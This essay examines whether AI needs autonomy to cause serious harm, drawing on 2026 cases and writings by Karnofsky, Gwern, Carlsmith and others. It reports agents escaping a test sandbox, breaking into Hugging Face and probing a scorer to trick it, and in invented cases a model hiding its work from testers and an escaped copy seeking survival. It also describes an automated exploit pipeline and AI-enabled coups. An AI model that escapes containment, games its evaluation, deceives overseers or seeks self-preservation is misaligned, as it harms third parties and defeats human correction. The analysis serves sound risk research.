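# Whether AI Can Cause Serious Harm Without Autonomy: Human-Directed Misuse, Paid Computing Power and Computer-Misuse Law

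## The question and the background it needs

An AI system can do harm because a person uses it to, or it can do harm that nobody asked for. Writers on AI risk have argued for more than a decade about how much the danger depends on the system's autonomy, which roughly means how far it acts without a person deciding each step. Some hold that AI becomes a serious danger only once it acts by itself. Others hold that the danger lies in what its operators want, where operators are the people or organisations that set the system its task and run it. Two cases from 2026 illustrate the disagreement.

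In November federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people over a series of payment frauds. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the prosecutors allege that the three used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image in calls to the company's employees. The caller asked for help with a confidential deal and referred the employee to outside lawyers, whom the accused also impersonated. The employee then wired the money. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million, including over $11 million from one British financial technology company. The three are awaiting extradition, and no court has yet tested the charges.

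The other case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had closed off from the internet. They found login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its live systems. OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended", a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently. According to their findings, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 copies of the software joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

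In the fraud, the intent to steal clearly contributed a great deal to the danger, and autonomy contributed hardly anything. According to prosecutors, the software imitated people, while the accused made up the deal, steered the employees and controlled the bank accounts. In the break-in, nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face compromised, and the software linked the steps together over several days. In both cases, the system was good at getting past a defence, whether an employee's trust in a familiar voice or a server's security, and could reach something valuable behind it. People's decisions also mattered in the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and it did not connect its test to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

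### Models, agents and access

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next, and that can therefore write answers, plans and computer code. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies measure and price the use of their models by the token, so a long task costs more than a short one. (Voice cloning relies on a different sort of model, which produces sound.)

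By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. OpenAI's test environment could offer a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The loop can run without a person. An operator can require approval for every command or leave the system unattended, and the underlying model may be the same in both cases. Autonomy therefore depends on how people set up the system as well as on what the model can do.

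Operators get hold of models in two main ways. Most use a company's service. The model stays on the company's machines, customers send it requests over the internet, and the company can keep records, refuse requests or close an account. Refusing the right requests is hard, though. Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) that a model cannot detect what its user intends to do with an email, so a filter strict enough to stop fraudulent emails will probably stop honest ones too. Other operators download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer then cannot monitor what they do or take the model back.

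### Misuse, accident and loss of control

People who study AI risk usually begin by asking whether anyone intended the harm. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describe a field worried about intentional misuse and accidents, where researchers try to prevent accidents largely through alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend. Alignment in this sense helps very little against misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to steal.

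Many writers treat loss of control, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it, as a separate category. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, places it under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The report's other two categories are malicious use and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. The fraud is malicious use under any scheme. The break-in is harder to classify. It was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but it was also a loss of control until OpenAI contained it.

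Writers define misuse differently. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as well as deliberate attacks. Hoffmann limits the term to malicious users who use a system against its developer's purposes. She concedes that her division between intentional and unintentional harm is a simplification, because many incidents come from negligence or disregard of foreseeable harm. A middle course is to speak of human-directed misuse when a person wants the harm or knowingly accepts it. This includes an operator who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway, but not one who carelessly fails to see it.

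### The debate over tools and agents

The debate about AI autonomy predates the systems it now concerns. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that warned of catastrophe from superintelligent machines. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he objected that the group assumed such a machine would be an agent. By this he meant software that acts to achieve a goal, a broader category than a language model in a loop. He used two short programs to show how a tool differs from an agent. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D, but the tool then presents the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out A.

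Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another route. He thought almost all existing software worked this way or could easily do so, and that very advanced AI could too and would be much safer if it did.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. If a human accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else, even infinitely, makes the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision can therefore at most double its speed, while a rival that removes the overseer can go faster. The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses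 which data to examine and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act, since it can always decline to act and so behave like a tool.

Gwern has turned out largely right about the economics. Developers now sell their leading models for use as agents, and customers want them that way. But both writers were concerned mainly with what software might do against its users' wishes. Karnofsky's tool is safe in that it does not deceive its user. If the user is a criminal, the tool calculates the best plan for the crime and displays it clearly, and the criminal then carries it out. Gwern mentions that people could misuse even a safe system of this kind, but only in one line of a long essay, while summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

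*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors from universities, research groups and OpenAI, examined in detail what AI would change for people with bad purposes. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. One of its examples was synthetic speech used to impersonate people. The cases that can test these forecasts came later.

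### Two claims that people run together

Examples like the voice fraud support the claim that AI can cause serious harm without autonomy (the not-needed claim). People often draw a much stronger conclusion from them, that the harm AI does depends on what its operators intend and not on whether it acts by itself (the intentions-only claim). The examples do not support that conclusion, just as an arson in a house with sound wiring does not show that wiring has nothing to do with fires.

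One clear example of serious harm with very little autonomy is enough to establish the not-needed claim. Because the intentions-only claim is general, serious harm that no operator intended would refute it, and so would cases where more autonomy leads to more harm while the operator's intention stays the same.

Hoffmann describes a case that supports the not-needed claim and counts against the intentions-only claim. Some immigrants to the United Kingdom met the requirement to show that they knew English by taking a test run by the organisation ETS. To catch people who had paid someone else to sit the test, ETS used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have raised doubts about its accuracy. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but reviewers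 still agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. The software only compared voices. Officials intended to cancel visas, but they meant to punish cheats, and nobody intended to punish people because of a software error.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intended the harm** | The voice-cloning fraud, as prosecutors allege it | Attackers who set agents to break into a target |
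| **Nobody intended the harm** | The British visa cancellations | The intrusion into Hugging Face |

If the intentions-only claim were true, the bottom row would contain no serious cases. Somebody was careless in each of those cases, and carelessness is also a fact about operators, but a defender who counts it as intention has changed the claim. Somebody decided to run every AI system, so if "intention" covers any decision that turned out badly, no case could count against the claim. The weaker claim that operators' choices matter even when they mean no harm still holds, but few people would dispute it.

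The claim that AI doesn't need autonomy to cause serious harm is much better supported, at least for harm on the scale of the visa cancellations. Whether it also holds for larger harms depends on what counts as serious.

### How serious is serious

We can separate serious harm into three levels. The lowest is the loss of money, property, livelihoods or legal rights on a scale that hurts a big organisation or thousands of people. The alleged fraud and the visa cancellations belong here. The Hugging Face intrusion reaches this level at most.

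The next kind of serious harm is death, especially on a large scale. Hoffmann notes fatal crashes involving driver-assistance software, but these kill a few people at a time. She also discusses military systems that help to select targets, which are meant to cause harm and can do so without malfunctioning. These systems are the nearest thing to a recorded example of people directing AI to kill on a large scale, although we would need more evidence to say how many of the deaths would have happened without the AI. The evidence on biological weapons gives reason for caution but is not a record of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to make such weapons.

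The highest level is the lasting loss of political freedom, where a small group gains control that the population cannot undo. Center on Long-Term Risk goes further, to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Evidence about one level of harm does not automatically apply to the next. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents from a public database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to models' capabilities. Many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose software. This is good evidence that ordinary harm does not require advanced AI. But the database relies on press reports, and frequent small harms are weak evidence of what it would take to kill thousands of people or subjugate a country. The claim that AI could threaten political freedom without autonomy rests on scenarios and on arguments about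 what a determined group could do with a capable and obedient system.

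## What autonomy means, and how it comes in degrees

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". Totschnig explains in *Fully autonomous AI* that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance towards a goal that somebody has set. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense because it chooses when to brake and change lanes, even though its passenger chose the destination. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, the ability to choose one's own goals, so a car that was autonomous in their sense could choose its own destination.

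Both kinds of autonomy come in degrees. Autonomy in execution is the number of steps a system carries out between one human decision and the next. Autonomy in aims is how far a system pursues ends that no person gave it. The self-driving car has plenty of autonomy in execution and none in aims. A system can also have some autonomy in aims but hardly any in execution. For example, training might leave an AI adviser that can only answer questions with an unintended bias towards one supplier. Its user makes every purchase, but its advice serves an end that no person gave it.

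It can be hard to tell whether a system has adopted a new goal or is pursuing its assigned one by unwelcome means. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which nobody had asked them to do. One way to decide is to ask whether the system would drop such an activity if it stopped helping with the assigned task. If OpenAI is right that the break-in was a by-product of trying to solve the test, the agents had a lot of autonomy in how they carried out the task but not much in choosing their aims.

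Writers on AI risk disagree about how much autonomy an AI could have over its aims. According to Totschnig, most of them think an AI could not rationally change its final goal, because abandoning a goal is a bad way to achieve it. He thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a system with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its goal. He claims only that we can't rule this out, not that anyone could build such a system today.

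### Grading autonomy in execution

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At the second, the model's output determines which of two paths the program takes. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and what inputs to give it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent controls the loop of repeated steps, including whether to continue. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

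Others look at what the user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles, from a user who runs the work and calls on the agent for help to one who only observes. In its example, a user asks the same agent, with the same tools and computer, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the next, they divide the work, and the user can take over at any point. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research, occasionally asking the user which topics to pursue. The user can pause it or ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

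A third way to grade autonomy, reviewed in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), is by human oversight. A person "in the loop" has to approve actions, a person "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a person "off the loop" does neither.

These scales mostly agree about simple systems, but people often mean different things by "full" autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues call a system fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Coding agents already write and run new code, so they are at or near the top of Mitchell's scale, but a coding agent that does what its user asked is not fully autonomous under Adewumi and colleagues' definition. This ambiguity helps explain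 how *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a September survey, could repeat the view that no fully autonomous agents were yet in operation, two months before Google announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

### Capability, consciousness and correction

Capability is what someone can get done with given people, tools, money and time. A more capable model can usually work for longer without help, so capability and autonomy tend to rise together. But an operator can make a very capable agent ask before every action. Feng and colleagues also point out that a weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple task. One of their examples is an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large numbers of sums in the background all day.

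*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations rate each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for how much it may do alone. People do seem to limit what agents do alone. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that agents worked with far less autonomy than capability tests suggested they could. *Defining AI Agents* notes that most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs and not how much its user is involved.

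Autonomy doesn't require consciousness either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which doesn't require anything like a human mind. A robot can cross a room and do complicated things there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI agents are not known to have mental states in the traditional sense. Whether a machine feels anything may matter a great deal for how we should treat it, but it doesn't change how much damage a break-in does.

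Freedom from human correction is a separate matter, which concerns whether people can stop, change or overrule a system. An autonomous weapon might select its own targets while its commander keeps the power to call off the attack, a power some campaigners regard as part of "meaningful human control". A landmine has very little autonomy because it performs only one action, in response to pressure, but the soldier who buried it can't call it off from a distance. Autonomy in execution makes correction harder mainly because more happens before anyone looks. Autonomy in aims could also make it harder, because people trying to correct a system would be obstructing those aims.

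### Four invented cases

One writer on AI risk uses four invented cases set in 2028 to argue that the word "autonomous" is of little use in distinguishing misuse from other dangers.

In one, a financial firm adapts an open-weight model to trade. The firm limits how much money the system can use but lets it read much of the firm's internal data. The most profitable strategies would normally be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. People may review the trades, but they can't follow the reasoning and don't check very carefully, so nobody notices.

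In another, a terrorist group or hostile state tells an agent to plan how to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. The agent must keep the project secret and present the plan before carrying it out. It plans to kidnap an official but can't tell whether this would work, so it arranges a trial run on a stranger. It lures the victim with forged emails and hires contractors who believe they are helping with a surprise party, then reports that the plan is feasible. The group decides that the plan is too risky, shuts down the machine and erases the logs. Nobody in the group knows that the stranger is still locked in a rented room without food or water.

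In the third case, testers at an AI laboratory run a safety test in which they ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides its work from them and leaves a copy on a drive, ready to run once there is an internet connection. The testers conclude that the attempt failed. Days later the copy escapes and starts to work out what an autonomous AI would do. Since most people consider such systems dangerous and many countries ban them, it infers that it must be malevolent, and it begins to hide, gather resources and plan for its own survival.

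Finally, a group of developers who want to create a sentient machine tell their system to become self-aware and choose its own goals. It picks harmless-sounding ones, such as making money and improving its own reliability. It pays their company large dividends and consults the developers less and less. Eventually it controls almost all the capital assets on earth through intermediaries.

| | Who chose the end? | Who chose the means? | Who knew what was happening? |
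|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading system** | The firm, which wanted profit | The system | Nobody, though the firm could have checked |
| **Blackmail plot** | The group, which wanted a prisoner freed | The system, including a kidnapping that nobody ordered | The group knew about the plan but not the trial run |
| **Escaped copy** | The testers asked for autonomy, and the copy added survival | The system | Nobody |
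| **Self-directed system** | The system, on its developers' instructions | The system, with some approval early on | The developers at first, and later nobody |

All the systems have a lot of autonomy in how they carry out their tasks, but they differ much more in how much autonomy they have over their aims. The trading system and the blackmail agent work towards ends that people gave them. The escaped copy pursues survival, which its testers never requested, although it arrived at that aim by interpreting their request. The self-directed system has the most autonomy over its aims because people ordered it to choose its own.

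The writer concludes that autonomy is mostly a distraction when deciding whether a risk is "really" misuse. In each case the system was following instructions, and ordinary carelessness or bad intent was enough to cause the disaster. If following instructions rules out autonomy, none of these systems was autonomous, and perhaps nothing could be. The writer also warns that a system with less agency is not necessarily less dangerous.

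This is right about the label, since knowing that a system acted with great autonomy does not tell us whether its operator meant any harm. But the blackmail plot shows why we still need the distinction between misuse and accident. The plan to blackmail a government was misuse. The stranger's abduction was an accident in the course of it, because the group had neither ordered nor knowingly accepted it. The distinction works well as long as we apply it to each harm separately instead of giving the whole episode one label.

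It also affects what would help. A company that recognised the group and closed its account would have prevented both harms. Requiring a person to approve every payment and every message to an outsider would probably have saved the stranger, because the group would have learned of the trial run, but it would not have stopped the blackmail. The group did have a rule of this kind, but it was badly written. It required approval before the agent carried out the plan, and the agent did the damage while still planning.

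Autonomy in execution also helped to cause the abduction. If the group had the same intentions but the agent had to ask before each step, the group would either refuse the trial run, and the stranger would not be abducted, or agree to it, and the kidnapping would be deliberate. So the amount of autonomy can change both what happens and who is to blame, even though it doesn't settle whether a case is misuse. Invented cases are useful for testing concepts but can't show how often this occurs. A recent attack lets us test the same concepts on real events.

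### An attack with nobody in the loop

On 16 November 2026 Google's threat analysts described a hacking system they called exploit_agent, which they had found on a server the attackers left exposed. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the analysts believe the system carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end.

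When a software company releases a patch for a security flaw, anyone who compares the old code with the new can often work out what the flaw was, and websites that haven't installed the patch remain vulnerable. Exploit_agent, a system of several linked AI agents, took advantage of this by continually comparing versions of widely used web software. When a patch appeared, it inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and ran it. The agents ran on both leading commercial models and models hosted on the attackers' own machines. The server also held data from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder return and issue commands. One script removed the webshells of rival attackers.

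Unlike earlier attacks, exploit_agent did not need a person to act between the release of a patch and the attempt to break in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers a campaign from earlier in the year in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours. Yet Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google said in September it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. The November report also describes attackers who used publicly available hacking agents to automate single steps of an intrusion.

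It was therefore highly autonomous in execution, but nothing in the findings suggests that it was autonomous in its aims. Somebody built the system to attack websites, and somebody had to supply the keys that gave it access to the models. Its settings file includes a comment, in Russian, with an instruction to put the keys "right here, not in the chat". The victims' data also suggested that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. In the table's terms, people chose the end, and the system chose many of the means within a method that people had designed. We can't say how closely those people followed what it was doing, but they had built it to break into computers, so they at least knowingly accepted that it would. That makes the attack human-directed misuse, even though no human was in the loop.

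The case supports the view that autonomy is a poor test for misuse. Exploit_agent and the agents that broke into Hugging Face both worked through an intrusion without step-by-step direction, but only one of the two operators wanted a break-in.

It is weaker evidence about whether autonomy made the attack worse. Google thinks it highly likely that more attackers will adopt such systems, because they are easy to set up and scale. But Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers are mostly still going after known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". According to Riley, systems that run without restraint also leave noisy traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

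### The case that autonomy itself raises risk

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people increases as users give up more control to an agent. All four worked at Hugging Face and published this argument 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Part of their argument is that language models make mistakes, and that in a long task one mistake can lead to others before anyone checks. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 unchecked steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A person who checked the work every ten steps could catch many of the errors before they spread, though the agent itself would be no more accurate.

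Autonomy can also make an agent harder to limit. People design safeguards for the actions they can foresee, and actions that are safe separately may be harmful in combination. At lower levels of autonomy, developers choose which functions an agent can call, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may get around such limits in a way nobody thought to block. An outsider can also hijack an agent by inserting instructions into what it reads, and a hijacked agent can do more damage if it has broad access and nobody is monitoring it.

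Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error. A system with authority to retaliate by itself might have started a nuclear war without having any aims of its own.

This argument concerns autonomy in execution. At the top level of the authors' scale, the system is in control, but their sample code for that level still starts from a user's request. Adewumi and colleagues direct their argument mainly at systems that set their own objectives. But they also say that autonomous weapons that only adapt to their surroundings, without responsible human oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence.

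Mitchell and colleagues offer mostly conceptual evidence. They gathered statements about agents from marketing material, surveys, case studies and news reports, listed values such as privacy and safety, and reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect each one. They did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. They acknowledge that more autonomy can bring benefits, such as efficiency, and they recommend partly autonomous systems over fully autonomous ones. Their reasoning is persuasive where an operator means well, and if it is correct, it counts against the intentions-only claim.

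Requiring human approval is a safeguard only if the person in the loop is willing and able to refuse. The reviewers in the British visa case could refuse, but often went along with the software. In a deliberate attack, the person in the loop is the attacker. If exploit_agent had needed permission before each intrusion, its operator would presumably have agreed, and the requirement would have protected the French websites only by slowing the attack.

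## The argument that a human purpose is enough

The example of exploit_agent's operator suggests a more general argument. If somebody already wants a catastrophe and can plan one, the AI they use doesn't have to want it or plan it as well. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe by itself would combine advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power.
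2. The planning and the understanding don't have to be inside the AI. They only have to exist somewhere in the combination of people and AI.
3. People have both, and some people seek power or destruction.
4. AI can supply the capability that these people lack.

If all four are true, a catastrophe does not require an autonomous AI, which extends the not-needed claim to the most serious harms.

### Carlsmith's three properties

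In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes three properties of the systems that the first premise is about. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

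AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has only some of this. It plans, but its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't necessarily engage in agentic planning, because it may not be choosing its words to advance any objective.

None of these properties is the same as autonomy. Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner might only answer questions, and that a system might plan only after somebody gives it a task. A system could therefore have all three properties while a person approved everything it did.

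Carlsmith worries about systems that plan well, understand power and have a flawed objective. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system will usually have a reason to seek it and to resist people who try to stop it. He compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. People can usually notice and contain passive damage before it threatens everyone, but an intelligent opponent would try to keep them from doing so.

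Carlsmith doesn't say that every AI catastrophe would need these properties, so someone who fears human misuse is not contradicting him. He calls his subject "a very specific type of worry", and his estimate of the risk by 2070, about 5% at first and later more than 10%, covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI.

The argument does weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons for reassurance, however. He gives a 20% chance that people would have no strong incentive to build systems with all three properties, even if they could, because collections of specialised systems might do the same work. He would find it a substantial comfort if planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful in AI. But if a person can do the planning, a world of specialised systems is less safe than this suggests.

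### Letting a person do the planning

One essayist accepts Carlsmith's concern but thinks that human misuse could bring catastrophe sooner. The essayist makes the point by changing a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made well known. In the original, somebody gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine turns people into paperclips because they are made of useful matter.

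In the modified case, the machine is superb at optimising but can't plan strategically and doesn't understand its own situation. A person who wants power makes up for this by breaking a plan into steps that use the machine's abilities and making the decisions that call for judgement. They also hide the operation and expand it as it succeeds. Everyone else ends up dead or powerless, as in the original case.

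In the essayist's more realistic version, an intelligence agency has a system that is extraordinarily good at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis but sets no goals for itself. Staff direct it to break into foreign governments' computers, distort what people believe and make others dependent on services only the agency can provide. People decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to resistance.

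Carlsmith's machine was worse than contamination because it would hide from the people trying to clean it up. These cases show that a human can do the hiding instead. The machine's goal of making paperclips no longer matters, since the person is after power and would use whatever the machine was good at.

The cases are much weaker evidence that this could happen. The modified machine can defeat everyone else only because it is stipulated to be that powerful. The cases also depend on capability being possible without planning, which is doubtful for some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. It is hard to see how a system could outperform the best human hackers without planning its way through an unfamiliar network. Carlsmith warns against being too sure of this, because people have often guessed wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

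Since the essayist wrote in 2025, developers have built AI systems that are both capable and able to plan. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found their own way in, and so did exploit_agent. This weakens the essayist's claim that human misuse could become catastrophic years before AI can plan for itself. It doesn't weaken the main argument, because a system that plans well and obeys is more useful to a criminal than one that can't plan.

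The third premise is easier to defend. Carlsmith observes that almost everyone seeks power in some circumstances, particularly when it is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. If AI makes power easier to get, more people may seek it. Far fewer people want mass destruction for its own sake, but with a great enough capability, one of them might be able to cause it.

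### The Stuxnet comparison

The essayist's historical example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and was discovered in 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The program had no aims of its own. People spent years gathering intelligence, choosing the target and planning the attack, and built a weapon that did what they wanted. The essayist asks us to imagine the same arrangement with AI that is capable in many fields.

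Stuxnet is a good example of serious damage done by a machine with no autonomy in aims. But the essayist also describes it as entirely dependent on human direction, and that is true only of the preparation. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to reach them, recognise them and interfere with them without instructions from its makers. It therefore had quite a lot of autonomy in execution, although it followed fixed rules and could not make new plans. It also spread to many computers that its makers had no interest in damaging.

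The comparison also shows how much capability the people behind Stuxnet had to supply. A state could put years of skilled work into damaging one set of machines, but most people with bad intentions could not. The fourth premise is that AI would give them the capability they lack, and Stuxnet is not evidence for or against that.

### Does this only move agency around?

A critic could reply that the person and the AI together have all the properties Carlsmith describes. On this view, the two together are still a dangerous agent, so the argument confirms his account.

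Carlsmith gives some support to this reply. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan will affect earnings, another writes plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together the systems work to maximise the company's earnings within the law, although no single system has that goal. People could do some of these jobs.

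Philosophers also disagree about whether groups can be agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence, describes the philosopher Christian List's view that they can. List thinks an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A criminal gang together with its software might well meet these conditions.

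The human and the AI together may be an agent, as the critic says, but this doesn't show that the AI itself must be autonomous. The claim that autonomy isn't needed is only about the AI, which here contributes neither the aim nor the strategy. Carlsmith draws the line in the same place, since he counts organisations made up mainly of people, such as companies and nations, as human agents.

The essayist replies that whether the agency is in a person or in the AI matters in practice. Police can arrest people, and laws can deter them. People who direct AI systems also have to communicate, move money and obtain access, which gives investigators something to look for. If the dangerous objective is inside the AI, engineers have to find and correct it, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. List and his co-author Philip Pettit would probably approve of this reply, because they prefer explanations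 that show where people can most usefully intervene.

### The limit of human attention

The essayist adds that a person can direct only so many AI systems at once, while autonomous systems have no such limit. This helps to answer the critic, but in saying it the essayist also concedes that autonomy affects how much harm is possible.

Suppose one person runs a million agents, and each agent needs one decision from that person per day. If the person spends a minute on each decision and works ten hours a day, they can make 600 decisions a day. The first day's decisions would take them more than four and a half years.

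The person can get around this in three ways. They can keep the operation small, which limits the damage. They can recruit others to help with the decisions, as an intelligence agency would, but then they need many people who are willing to take part and stay quiet. Or they can give each agent more autonomy in execution, as exploit_agent's operator did.

The argument is strongest for harms that a few people can direct step by step, and for large organisations whose staff will cooperate. It is weaker for a small group that wants to do something enormous. Some weapons might be an exception, because a person may need a long time to make one but only a few decisions to use it.

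### An old worry about dangerous tools

Another objection is that the danger of human misuse is already familiar, since many technologies are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm. On this view, the new thing about AI is the possibility of a machine that pursues its own goals.

The essayist gives three reasons why AI differs from earlier dual-use technologies. The same system could help with science, manipulation, hacking and strategy, whereas a nuclear weapon can only destroy. Once a system exists, copying it costs almost nothing. And AI systems keep improving, so rules written for today's systems may not suit next year's.

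The breadth of AI is the most persuasive of these. Cheap copying matters too, although a copied model still needs computers to run on. In any case, the objection is not a good reason to reject the argument, because an old worry can be correct. Nuclear weapons have no agency, yet people could use them to kill a large part of humanity, so a catastrophe doesn't require an autonomous machine. This example doesn't show that AI gives anyone comparable power, so the argument still depends on its fourth premise.

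The essayist also argues that solving the problem of autonomous AI would not solve misuse, since engineers can give a system the right objectives without controlling who uses it. This is right about systems that simply do what their users want. But a system trained to refuse certain requests from anyone offers some protection, provided that the user can't undo the training.

### Could misuse be permanent?

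The strongest doubts concern permanence. People have recovered from wars, famines and tyrannies, and it is not obvious why they couldn't recover from the misuse of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people can cause severe harm using systems with little autonomy, but they insist that severe harm is different from a permanent loss. They distinguish three permanent outcomes:

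- extinction, in which no humans are left
- irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can't restore a civilisation with a future
- permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain meaningful influence over where civilisation goes

Anyone making an argument for any of these has to explain how the harm would spread, why nobody would stop it and why recovery would fail. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would be terrible, but by itself it would be almost no evidence that humanity could lose its future.

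The essayist answers that in the modified paperclip case, everyone except one person or a small group loses power for good. It makes no difference to the rest of humanity that the winner is human. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only a machine's victory could count as an existential catastrophe, but it does not explain why the winner would stay in power, given that dictators grow old and their supporters turn on them.

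*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can refuse, so no ruler ever holds all the power. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. A leader with loyal military robots would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd, and strikes would achieve little if AI did the work. The leader could eventually replace even their own supporters, who are often the people best placed to remove a ruler.

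Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They describe three dangers. AI systems in government or the military might be openly loyal to one leader. They might be secretly loyal to somebody in a way that testers can't detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's. A coup doesn't necessarily require control of a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop others from intervening.

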